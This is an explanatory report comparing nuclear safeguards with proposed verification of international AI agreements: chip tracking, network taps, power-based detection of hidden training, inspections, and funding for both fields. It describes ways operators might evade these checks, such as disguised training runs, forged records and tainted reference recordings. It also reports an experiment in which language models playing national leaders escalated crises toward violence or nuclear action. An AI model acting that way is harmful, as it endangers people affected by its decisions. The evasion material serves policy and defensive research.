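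Finding undeclared sites is the hardest part. States that have accepted the additional protocol must report on related activities, such as uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and must admit inspectors to some places on 24 hours' notice or less. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, which laboratories can test for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. Analysts in Vienna study satellite images and trade records. Even so, the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes.

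The IAEA uses two figures to decide how closely and how often to inspect. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough for a state to make one bomb. The timeliness goal is how quickly the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of that amount.

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
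| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The goals roughly follow the time a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. Low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment first, so inspectors can check it less often.

### Six layers of checks for AI

Baker and colleagues adapted the IAEA's approach to AI in July 2025, after a literature review and 18 interviews with experts. Under their plan, organisations would confidentially declare their large groups of AI chips and what they used them for. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

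- The operator really did the work it declared.
- That work followed the rules.
- The declared chips did no other large jobs.
- Nobody has a large, undeclared collection of chips.

A cheat needs to get past only one of these checks, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check. The plan covers work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, so it would not apply to home computers or most small companies.

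The team found six ways to make the checks and calls each one a layer. The development times in the table come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which gives rough estimates for similar technology.

| Layer | What it observes | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Security features in AI chips | The code and data that chips process | Hidden chips without the features | Existing features are probably too weak; better chips would take at least two years |
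| 2. Network taps | Data that passes between chips or servers | Work on the far side of the tap | Under two years to design and test one version, plus time to make and fit it |
| 3. Physical sensors | Power use and similar signals | Small jobs within the margin of error | Laboratory tests on individual chips |
| 4. Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Projects with a few loyal staff | Could start with little preparation |
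| 5. Interviews | Inconsistencies in what employees say | People who lie well | Could start with little preparation |
| 6. National intelligence | Human sources, communications and computer networks | Well-guarded projects | Already in use for other agreements |

**Security features in chips** would give inspectors the most complete information. A chip would start only with approved basic software, which would keep a signed record of the work the chip did. Some AI chips already have such features, but they protect better against ordinary criminals than against a government that controls the building or even the chip factory. Engineers also cannot repair many hardware flaws after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

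**Network taps** are separate devices that copy some of the data moving through a cluster, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. They could work with chips already in use, and their makers could design them purely for security. Taps between individual chips would reveal the most, but engineers would have to redesign some of the industry's fastest and most secret hardware to fit them. Taps between servers are easier to fit but reveal less. One of these could still fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it would have to save only random samples. Nobody has yet worked out how to reconstruct the operator's program reliably from such samples.

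**Physical sensors** are cruder. A power meter cannot identify a program, and a chip may use anything from less than 1% to about 90% of its capacity, depending on the job. Inspectors would therefore also rerun random pieces of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. If the results match and the declared jobs account for nearly all the computing, little capacity is left for a secret project. An operator might try to forge the records of a job it never ran. Researchers have proposed several defences against this but have tested them only a little.

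The other three layers depend on people. **Whistleblower programmes** would work best if employers couldn't tell which employees had reported something to inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest sending many employees on short, regular visits of equal length to an office that inspectors control. Frontier projects have employed many potential witnesses. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4 in 2023, and Google credited 1,254 for its first Gemini models. The number of witnesses could fall as AI does more of the engineering.

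**Interviews** might expose a violation that an employee did not mean to reveal. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but the team advises against developing them because governments could abuse them. **National intelligence** does not require the other state's cooperation, but an agency may be unable to show its evidence to other countries without exposing its source.

Baker and colleagues think that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. That seems optimistic for the three that rely on people, since a state with strong control over its citizens could weaken all three at once. The technical layers also share a weakness, because taps and sensors provide no information about chips that inspectors have never found. To address this, inspectors would have to track random samples of chips from the factory until their destruction, or chips would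 have to be designed to block unapproved work. Six layers are still much better than one, because anyone who tampers with a sensor needs accomplices, who might reveal the tampering.

### Can inspections replace missing technology?

Scher and Thiergart asked how the United States and China could verify an agreement on AI if they needed one soon. They assumed that either government might spend billions of dollars on cheating. They considered how to locate AI chips, confirm that known chips are not doing a large training run, and make sure that safety test results are genuine. They argued mainly that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

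The claim is most convincing for locating chips, which resembles counting fuel assemblies at a reactor. Inspectors would visit declared data centres, check serial numbers and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that governments could set up a chip register and start such inspections in less than a year. The alternative, locating chips by timing the signals they exchange with servers around the world, would take two to four years. New chips would be easier to track than old ones, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced kinds. Millions of older chips are already in use, and nobody has a complete list of them.

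Checking what the chips do is harder, because an inspector can't tell what a machine is computing by looking at it. Scher and Thiergart's best low-technology answer is to limit communication between groups of chips. An operator might connect 128 chips to one another at high speed but give the group only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still answer users' written questions, but it could not exchange data fast enough to take part efficiently in a much larger training run. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without reading any code. However, some legitimate work, such as processing video, might become impractical, and the limits could fail if researchers found ways to train models with less communication.

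Inspections help least with safety tests, because an inspector cannot tell whether the model being tested is the one the company uses. Secure hardware could check whether they match without revealing either model. Britain's AI Security Institute has already tried confidential evaluations of this sort in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. But secure hardware would not improve the tests themselves, and Scher and Thiergart accept that the science of evaluation is at an early stage.

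They conclude that verification is probably feasible even if governments need it very soon, but that the "vast majority" of the approaches they reviewed need years of research. Both can be true if governments give inspectors generous access while engineers develop less intrusive methods. Much of the early difficulty would then be political rather than technical, because a state that would accept a sealed sensor in ten years may not accept foreign inspectors next year.

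Mauricio Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification gives some support to starting with an imperfect system. He recommended that researchers develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and that governments build an initial system with known gaps, along with the legal authority and precedents to close those gaps quickly once they have the political will. The IAEA developed in much this way, though its members closed one of the largest gaps only after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme persuaded them to. Two years after Scher and Thiergart's estimate, governments have not taken the easiest step for AI, which is to create an international register of AI chips.

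### What laboratory tests have found

The most encouraging recent results concern physical sensors. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested an idea that Scher and Thiergart had described, in which inspectors record how a chip behaves during approved work and later look for anything different. He clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of the chip's activity.

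The permitted activities were answering prompts and sitting idle. Kimpson then ran training openly and in five disguised forms. His software had been given no examples of training, but it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted activity, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

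Two other teams took the more common approach and taught software to recognise training from labelled examples. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) reached 97% accuracy from a chip's electric current, even on families of models new to the software. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reached 98% across nine types of chip, using readings from the chips themselves. Both methods did worse against some disguises missing from their examples. Detection fell to 43% in one of Rahman and Tajdari's tests and to between 48% and 88% in some of Gargiulo and Kulp's, though a second test by Gargiulo and Kulp raised theirs to at least 98%.

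Kimpson's approach does not require inspectors to predict every disguise, but it depends on complete and untampered reference recordings. If inspectors forget to record one kind of permitted work, they usually notice because the monitor raises constant alarms. But if an operator slips training into the recordings, the monitor can miss hidden training later. Inspectors can catch some of these failures, but not all, by running known training and checking that the alarm sounds.

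The experiment also used a tiny model, with 168 million weights, while frontier models have many billions. Kimpson did not test an operator who kept adjusting a disguise to defeat the monitor. If every chip in a cluster of 10,000 produced a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face more than 1,000 an hour. That rate is based on one alarm, which is too few to establish the real rate. A practical system would combine readings from many chips, but someone still has to show that this works.

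Other proposals are at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It would calculate a short code from all the data passing through. An auditor could later ask for some of the original data, and the operator could not substitute a false version because its code would not match. The design splits the light in optical cables, so neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

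None of this work is a field test, in which inspectors from one country would check an operating AI data centre in another. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with pilot projects, then having expert attackers try to defeat the equipment, and only then mass-producing it.

### A worked example

Suppose that an agreement requires international approval for any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer has chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and uses them at 40% of that speed, so each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds. The number of chips needed to finish in that time is therefore:

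10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000

If each chip and its share of the supporting equipment use 1.4 kilowatts, the cluster needs about 40 megawatts. A site of that size would be fairly hard to hide from neighbours, electricity suppliers and satellites.

The table shows how the result changes if algorithms become three times as efficient, which is about a year's progress by the estimate in MIRI's draft treaty, and then three times as efficient again.

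| Efficiency of algorithms | FLOP for the same ability | Chips for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| Three times better | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 | 13.5 MW |
| Nine times better | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |

If the threshold stays at 10²⁶ FLOP, a model that initially takes that much compute to train will no longer need approval once an improvement cuts the compute required to a third. A developer who trains right up to the limit will then get a model that would once have required 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After three such improvements, the original model would take 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Faster chips would further reduce the number of machines needed to train it.

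Governments can lower the threshold, but then inspectors have to find smaller clusters among more legitimate users. If the threshold is low enough, even clusters of ordinary computers can exceed it. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming processors have about the same computing power as 33 H100 chips. By that measure, about 50 gaming processors could exceed MIRI's proposed limit of 16 H100s.

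The example also shows why the IAEA's timeliness goals are hard to copy. The first run takes about 2.9 million chip-days, which could serve as a kind of significant quantity. With 29,000 chips, it lasts 100 days, so a monthly check would catch it in progress. An operator with 290,000 chips could finish in ten days, between two monthly checks. Inspectors could check more often, but Baker and colleagues estimate that making most methods ten times faster would make them cost about ten times as much.

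Measurement error is a problem here, much as it is at a plutonium plant. If inspectors could account for the work of those 290,000 chips only to within 10%, the unexplained tenth would be enough for the whole 100-day run. After the first improvement in algorithms, an error of a little over 3% would be enough.

For these reasons, Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems and give governments time to prepare defences before similar abilities spread. They do not think it could keep any fixed level of ability out of reach forever. If defences took longer to prepare, states could also slow the growth of computing power by limiting chip manufacturing. This aim is more modest than stopping the spread of a weapon, but more realistic.

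### Would inspections expose secrets?

A company's model weights and training methods are very valuable to its rivals. Scher and Thiergart think governments might one day consider this information as sensitive as the location of their nuclear weapons. A state might reject inspections to protect it, even if the state intended to comply with an agreement.

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a milder form of this problem for decades. Hosts accompany them throughout a visit. The inspectors can read an instrument's records on site so that it never has to transmit anything, and the facility's owner can take apart a random sample of the instruments to look for spying equipment. Baker's study found that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, although the information would have been useful in an attack.

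The main proposal for AI is a small computer centre guarded by both sides. The inspectors would supply the machines so that they could trust the results, while the host would control the doors and cables so that it could limit what left the building. A program inside would examine the company's model and data and report only whether they passed. The host could verify that this one-word answer was too short to contain the model.

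No two rival states have built such a centre. The existing alternative, a chip feature called Confidential Computing that processes data without revealing it to the machine's owner, has a mixed record. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in this and related security technology made by Intel and its competitor AMD. A simple pass or fail also works poorly when the evidence is unclear. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and might finally demand to read the code or have the chips switched off. Each step would reveal more or cost more, so the parties would need to agree in advance on who could order it.

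### Distributed training, later training and deployment

Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several smaller data centres. This weakens any verification system that relies on finding large buildings, and Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors might have to monitor sites with only about 5,000 chips. They propose tracking the chips, which a developer needs wherever it trains. Tracking would fail too if people learned to train frontier models on thousands of ordinary home computers. Baker and colleagues think the verification layers that rely on people might still work, because many people would have to take part and any of them could report it.

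Another objection is that limits on initial training cover a shrinking part of the problem. Developers also improve a finished model with further training, or let it use more computing power on each question. Scher and Thiergart concentrated on initial training partly because it was easier to define, and they accept that an agreement might have to cover these methods too. A system that accounts for all the time on monitored chips would automatically include later training. But classifying the work is harder when a model generates its own training material, because running a model is then part of training one. Such training also makes it harder to use one of the main defences against forged records, which requires developers to train on their data in a random order.

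Rules on deployment (how people use a finished model) are the hardest to verify. For a service with millions of users, inspectors could regenerate a small sample of its answers to confirm that the approved model produced them. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the necessary data would add at most 0.01% to the cost of running the model. But neither this sampling nor power meters would detect a criminal group running a few copies of a dangerous model. Scher and Thiergart propose keeping the weights of such models inside closely monitored data centres, so that inspectors could check every copy. This could work only if the weights have never been published or stolen.

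## How many people and how much money does each field have?

Nuclear arms control gets far more public money than AI governance, but far less charitable money than AI safety. Donors gave about 12 times as much to AI safety in 2025 as to nuclear issues in an average year before 2021. But most of the AI safety money pays for technical research, security and training. Probably between 50 and 240 non-profit researchers and campaigners work mainly on agreements between states about AI, according to the rough estimate explained below.

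### What states pay for nuclear checks

The IAEA's *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026. Nuclear verification, which includes inspections, gets €171.4 million, or 39% of the operating budget. The rest goes to areas such as nuclear power, medicine, farming, safety and administration. The document also gives a total of €759 million, which adds a €129.1 million programme of technical help for member states and €187.6 million of work that the regular budget does not cover and that would need voluntary contributions.

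The agency employs about 2,500 people. Carlson and Tilemann (2026), in a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, write that "some 800" of them are inspectors. That figure is probably closer to the size of the whole safeguards department, which also employs analysts, technicians and managers. The agency has previously reported around 300 inspectors.

The agency's budget is shrinking in real terms because member states agreed to "zero nominal growth", which keeps the budget the same in euros while costs rise. Compared with the agency's original proposal, this is a cut of 3.8% a year, or €51 million over 2026 and 2027. The G-77 (2026), a group of developing countries, pointed out in May that the draft budget for 2027 would make a second such reduction. The EU (2026) warned at the same meeting that repeated real cuts would eventually affect the agency's work, but supported the draft.

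Unpaid dues are a more urgent problem. According to the EU, members still owed €124.2 million for 2025, more than a quarter of that year's budget. In June 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told its board that it could cover operations only until mid-August, and more than half of the member states had not paid that year's dues (EU, 2026). The crisis had not ended by September. Carlson and Tilemann blame late payment by the richest members, especially the United States and China, which together owe 45% of the annual budget.

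The test-ban organisation in Vienna is smaller, with an annual budget of about $130 million and around 300 staff in the mid-2020s.

Some national budgets are much larger. The US Congress gave the National Nuclear Security Administration about $2.58 billion for non-proliferation in the 2024 financial year, roughly five times the IAEA's regular budget. The money pays for work such as securing nuclear material, developing ways to detect weapons programmes and preparing for nuclear emergencies. The agency also received about $19.1 billion that year for its work on American warheads, which does not belong in a comparison of governance funding.

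### Why the totals for nuclear charity disagree

Estimates of charitable giving on nuclear issues in 2018 range from $37 million to $83.7 million. All come from data collected by Candid, which tracks foundations' grants, and the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of donors. The two organisations publish an annual index and maintain an online database, the Peace and Security Funding Map.

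The index for 2017 is Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group's *Peace and Security Funding Index* (2019). Social TV's *Peace and security funders awarded $377 million in 2018, study finds* summarises the next index. The totals from the Map are second-hand, taken from a question on the forecasting website Manifold, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*.

| Year | Index | Map, as listed by Manifold |
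|---|---|---|
| 2016 | | $45.9 million |
| 2017 | $48.1 million | $72.9 million |
| 2018 | $52 million | $83.7 million |
| 2019 | | $49.8 million |
| 2020 | | $33.5 million |
| 2021 | | $27.2 million |

*Carnegie Corporation of New York Among Nuclear Security Funders* (Longley, 2020) gives the lowest figure for 2018, $37 million. This looks like an early count, since Longley's figures cover 1,471 peace and security grants worth about $240 million, while the later index covers more than 2,500 grants worth $376.8 million. The two counts are consistent, as nuclear issues make up about 15% of the money in the first and 14% in the second.

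The gap between the index and the Map is harder to explain. According to Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group's *Peace and Security Funding Index*, the Map includes data from the US government, while the index covers foundations and public charities. US government grants could account for the Map's extra $32 million in 2018, but this is a guess. The Map may also include grants that donors reported after the index came out. For charitable funding alone, $52 million is the safer figure for 2018.

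The Map's totals fall by two-thirds between 2018 and 2021, but the real decline was probably smaller. Manifold's list seems to date from 2022, and donors often report grants late. The count for 2018 grew by more than half after Longley's article was published, so the total for 2021 may have grown too.

An average over several years is less sensitive to these problems. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) estimated that private donors gave about $47 million a year, using data mostly from 2014 to 2020. She had worked for the Peace and Security Funders Group and knew the data well, though she wanted new donors to join the field.

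### What happened after MacArthur left

Toma estimates that the MacArthur Foundation supplied about $15 million of that $47 million. In 2015, the foundation made nuclear risk one of its four "big bets", which were large, time-limited programmes reviewed halfway through. It wanted to end the production of material for nuclear weapons and eliminate the stockpiles.

An evaluation in February 2021 found that MacArthur's nuclear programme had no path to its medium- and long-term goals within the time allowed, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. MacArthur decided to make a final round of about $30 million in grants and then leave the field. By the time of the article, it had given $21.3 million of this to 28 organisations, including $9.2 million to keep nuclear dialogues going. The programme closed in 2023, according to Inside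 Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*.

MacArthur judged the field by whether it had achieved a very ambitious goal, even though the field mostly tries to prevent things. MacArthur's managers still credited grantees with producing credible policy ideas and keeping communication channels open between governments. A foundation is entitled to prefer causes where it expects more progress, but the experts MacArthur had supported could not easily replace a third of their field's charitable income, and some relied on the foundation for most of their own.

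Toma expected a smaller loss than the headlines suggested, because Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, planned to give about $10 million a year to nuclear work. She estimated the remaining gap at about $5 million a year from 2024, but still feared a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain".

In April 2025 several donors formed a consortium to fund work on nuclear dangers, with up to $10.2 million to start. The organiser, the Carnegie Corporation of New York (a foundation separate from the Carnegie Endowment think tank), promised up to $4 million over two years, according to its *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025). The other donors were Longview, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) reports that the consortium would spend the full sum over two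 years. That is about $5 million a year, which would close the gap Toma predicted if all of it were new. But the Carnegie Corporation and Longview already funded nuclear work, so only some of the money can be new.

Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) lists grants to 20 organisations. Eight of them applied through the consortium and received about $3 million in total. Carnegie is now the largest charitable funder of nuclear security. According to Longley, it planned to give about $8 million to nuclear issues in 2020, so its support seems to have held steady, at least before adjusting for inflation, without growing to replace MacArthur's.

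### Budgets and staff of the official AI bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute has the most resources of the national institutes for which comparable figures are easy to find. In 2025 it reported funding of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. That funding is large even by the standards of arms control, since the nuclear test-ban organisation costs about 50% more.

The American institute started with much less, as Congress allowed it up to $10 million in the 2024 financial year. The US government has more resources for testing AI than this budget covers, because the National Security Agency now does some of that work. The agency does not publish its detailed spending.

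The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, economists and administrators. Only some of them supervise the most capable models, while others promote European AI or work on other parts of the AI Act. The IAEA's staff also includes people who aren't nuclear inspectors, such as agricultural scientists.

The 40 members of the UN's scientific panel are outside experts, not full-time staff, though UN officials support their work. The officials who organise the annual Global Dialogue get no new money from the UN's regular budget, so they have to find the time and funds elsewhere.

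Companies and charities also contribute to official programmes. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) describes a research fund of more than £27 million run by the British institute, with backers that include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British researchers computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years, for work on the safety and security of AI agents. At Nvidia's valuation, that is $50 million a year, a little over half of the institute's budget in 2025, but researchers can't use computing power to hire staff such as treaty lawyers.

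### What donors give to AI safety

Manifund, a platform for charitable projects, keeps a running list of the main AI safety donors. The table below uses its figures from 1 November 2026.

| Donor | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
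| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| Six smaller donors | $32 million | $93 million |
| Total | About $566 million | About $1.85 billion |

The totals are simple sums and probably too high. Some donors give money to others on the list, so the same dollar can be counted twice. Several of the 2026 figures are targets or estimates. Longview has removed its $200 million target from its website, and the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, so it may include work unrelated to AI.

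Even a much lower total would far exceed what nuclear donors have ever given. In July 2026 Coefficient announced a single grant of $160 million to an organisation called Resolution. Nuclear donors would take more than three years to give that much at the average rate Toma calculated.

Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy, made 232 of the grants listed for 2025. Of the $409 million, $324.3 million came from its fund for AI and $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks. Coefficient said that it had committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. The $58 million difference isn't a reliable estimate of its governance grants, because the $351 million includes grants missing from the public database. It also wouldn't separate international governance from work on American or European law.

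### How much goes to international governance?

The bulletin doesn't give a separate total for work on agreements between states, and only two of the donors it profiles list international work among their main interests.

Astralis, a foundation based in Britain and Sweden, funds international cooperation in Asia, including China, and AI safety and governance in Europe. Its grantees include the Simon Institute in Geneva. Astralis gave more than $30 million to over 15 organisations in its first 18 months, or roughly $20 million a year. It planned to raise about $100 million in 2026.

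The second is the Global Technology Risk Foundation in Berlin. In September 2026 its co-founder, the investor Jan Beckers, committed €50 million over three to seven years, or about €7 million to €17 million a year. International agreements and verification are one of six areas the foundation supports, so they may get only a fraction of the money.

The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two 12-month grants for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Packard is one donor, so the dialogues may have a larger budget. For comparison, Carnegie's January 2026 grants included $350,000 for unofficial talks between American and Russian experts and $500,000 for the US branch of Pugwash. Unofficial diplomacy is cheap in both fields because it mostly needs travel, meeting rooms and a few organisers.

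A rough headcount can give an idea of the total. The rule here is to count people outside government whose main job concerns agreements or institutions between states for AI. Sixteen organisations have a visible programme on the subject:

- **Research groups:** the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, GovAI, RAND, the Institute for Law and AI, the Carnegie Endowment, the Simon Institute, New York University's Center on International Cooperation and The Future Society.
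- **Treaty drafters and campaigners:** MIRI's Technical Governance Team, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute.
- **Dialogue organisers and Chinese centres:** the Safe AI Forum, Brookings, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, Concordia AI and Fudan's centre in Shanghai.

Suppose that each has between three and 15 people who meet the rule. Three would be a lead researcher and two colleagues, while 15 would be a large programme for this field. The range is then:

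16 × 3 = 48 people, to 16 × 15 = 240 people

If each person costs $200,000 a year, including rent, travel and support staff, the field spends between $9.6 million and $48 million a year. That would be 2% to 8% of what the listed donors gave to AI safety in 2025.

These are assumptions, and a proper census could find a number outside the range. The estimate is too low in that it leaves out individual academics and smaller groups, but Chinese researchers may cost much less than $200,000 each, which would lower it. Astralis's early spending fits within the range. If Astralis spends $100 million a year and gives most of it to international governance, the upper estimate will soon be too low.

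### The two fields side by side

| Level | Nuclear arms control | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty bodies | IAEA: €442.1 million, including €171.4 million for verification (2026 budget, IAEA); "some 800" inspectors (2026, Carlson and Tilemann), probably most of the safeguards department | No treaty body for frontier AI; UN scientific panel with 40 outside experts (2026, UN) |
| | Test-ban organisation: about $130 million and 300 staff (mid-2020s, the organisation's own figures) | |
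| National governments | US non-proliferation programme: about $2.58 billion (2024, Congress) | UK institute: about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff (2025, the institute) |
| | | US institute: up to $10 million (2024, Congress) |
| | | EU AI Office: more than 125 staff (2025, European Commission) |
| Charity and non-profit researchers | $52 million (2018, Social TV); about $47 million a year (mostly 2014–2020, Toma) | All AI safety: about $566 million (2025, sum of Manifund's figures) |
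| | | International governance only: $10 million to $48 million and 48 to 240 people (2026, the estimate above) |

The bottom row gives the closest comparison, between charitable funding for nuclear issues and for international AI governance. Both pay for research, dialogues and campaigns on what states should agree to. The AI funding may be about the same size or several times smaller. Most of the money for AI safety as a whole pays for work with no real nuclear equivalent, such as studying why a model gives the answers it does. The popular impression that AI has plenty of money comes from that larger total.

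Comparing figures from different rows can make work on AI look either neglected or nearly as well funded as nuclear non-proliferation. The American non-proliferation budget is nearly 270 times the lowest estimate for international AI governance, but only 1.4 times what donors expected to give to AI safety as a whole in 2026. Both ratios compare different kinds of work, because the government budget pays for detectors, laboratories and guards at nuclear sites, whereas the charities mainly pay people to think, write and persuade.

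Toma's report contains a similar mismatch. She compares about $42 million in annual donations with $63.4 billion of American government spending, a ratio of about 1,500 to one. The larger figure matches official projections of the average annual cost of building and operating nuclear forces. The comparison shows how little money outside critics have relative to the institutions they criticise, but it doesn't measure how much governments spend on controlling the weapons.

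Both columns also leave out what nuclear plant operators spend on records and staff for safeguards, and what AI companies spend on their safety teams. If a future AI agency required companies to log every large training run, the companies would bear much of the expense, so the agency's budget would understate the cost of the system.

### Who the money depends on

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the donations to AI safety that Manifund lists for 2025. Its share is expected to fall to 54% in 2026, mainly because other donors plan to give more. The MacArthur Foundation supplied about a third of charitable funding for nuclear work before it left, so Coefficient's departure would remove a larger share of its field's donations.

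That figure understates how much comes from one household. Coefficient gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round for 2026, and he is one of the backers of Lightcone Commons. A researcher with grants from all three could lose them together if Moskovitz withdrew his support.

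Much of the money also has links to AI companies. The clearest case is the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, one of the company's founders, leads the foundation's AI safety work. A treaty that slowed OpenAI down would probably reduce the foundation's wealth, so groups that draft such treaties have good reason to look for other donors.

People or organisations behind several of the largest AI safety donors invested early in Anthropic, a company that international rules would restrict. When Anthropic announced its first large investment round in May 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's original donor, as the lead investor. The other investors included Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which has since become Macroscopic. Some may have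 since sold or given away their shares.

These donors don't necessarily protect Anthropic. Tallinn's stated funding priorities include speed limits for AI, off-switches and certification of data centres, all of which could cost the company money. He has also promised at least $5 million towards a prize for inspections between competing AI laboratories. But grantees may avoid positions they think their donors would dislike, even if no donor asks them to, and outsiders could not easily detect this.

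Coefficient has tried to reduce the problem. In October 2026 it said that it and Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, would by default donate their entire stake in any AI or biosecurity company they invest in to the Against Malaria Foundation. This is meant to keep its policy grants independent of any financial interest in the companies. The announcement covers the two organisations' investments, not any shares their donors own personally. Astralis has a stricter rule and refuses money from major AI companies, their employees, and governments or political parties active in AI policy. It says it has well over a dozen donors and that none dominates.

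Public money would not automatically end dependence on a few funders. The IAEA's members are legally required to pay dues, yet the agency nearly ran out of cash because a few large contributors paid late. An AI agency that divided its costs similarly would also rely heavily on the United States and China, the two countries it would most need to inspect. Its founders could give it a reserve that covers more than a few weeks of work. In 2026, the IAEA's secretariat asked to increase its reserve to one-twelfth of the regular budget, about €37 million, enough to run the agency for a month.

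## What is the main obstacle: people, money or political agreement?

The main obstacle is the lack of political agreement. The United States and China could start negotiating limits on frontier AI with the experts and money that already exist, and adding more of both would not by itself make either government accept inspectors. But the shortage of experts would become serious as soon as talks began, and the lack of money is already a serious problem in poorer countries.

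### Are there too few experts?

Two researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that works on nuclear verification, argue directly that expertise is missing. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks before, but that its diplomats and inspection methods are not ready for AI. They want AI researchers to take a leading role in preparing both. They focus on military AI, but expect frontier models to become part of military systems.

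They contrast AI with a problem that inspectors solved under the INF Treaty. The Soviet Union had two missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside, and the treaty banned only the SS-20. Experts developed a device that told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No instrument yet lets researchers look inside an AI model and prove to experts in two rival countries that it will not do something dangerous.

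That matters if governments let models influence military decisions. In an experiment that Fujimoto and Benz describe, five language models played national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A government that relied on such a model could break a promise it meant to keep, and its rival could not have checked for this in advance.

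This is a good argument for involving AI researchers in verification, but a weaker one for having them lead. Seismologists designed much of the monitoring for the test ban, but diplomats negotiated the treaty. Fujimoto and Benz also don't estimate how many specialists are missing. They accept that getting military powers to be more open about their AI looks like "an insurmountable hurdle" for now, so even their paper gives some support to the view that political agreement is the main obstacle.

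There is no reliable census of the field, and most of the evidence for shortages is indirect. A few names recur in the research on verification. Mauricio Baker wrote the 2023 study of nuclear lessons and led the 2025 study of six layers of checks, while Aaron Scher co-wrote both the main survey of methods and MIRI's draft treaty. The field is small enough that losing either of them would make a noticeable difference. Even fewer people draft treaty articles, and one team has done most of that work.

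Many diplomats are new to the subject. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at July's Global Dialogue had never taken part in a debate on AI, according to Berliner Zeitung. Specialists on China are scarce because a useful intermediary has to understand the technology, read policy documents in both languages and have the trust of officials in both capitals. The same people keep appearing in the unofficial dialogues.

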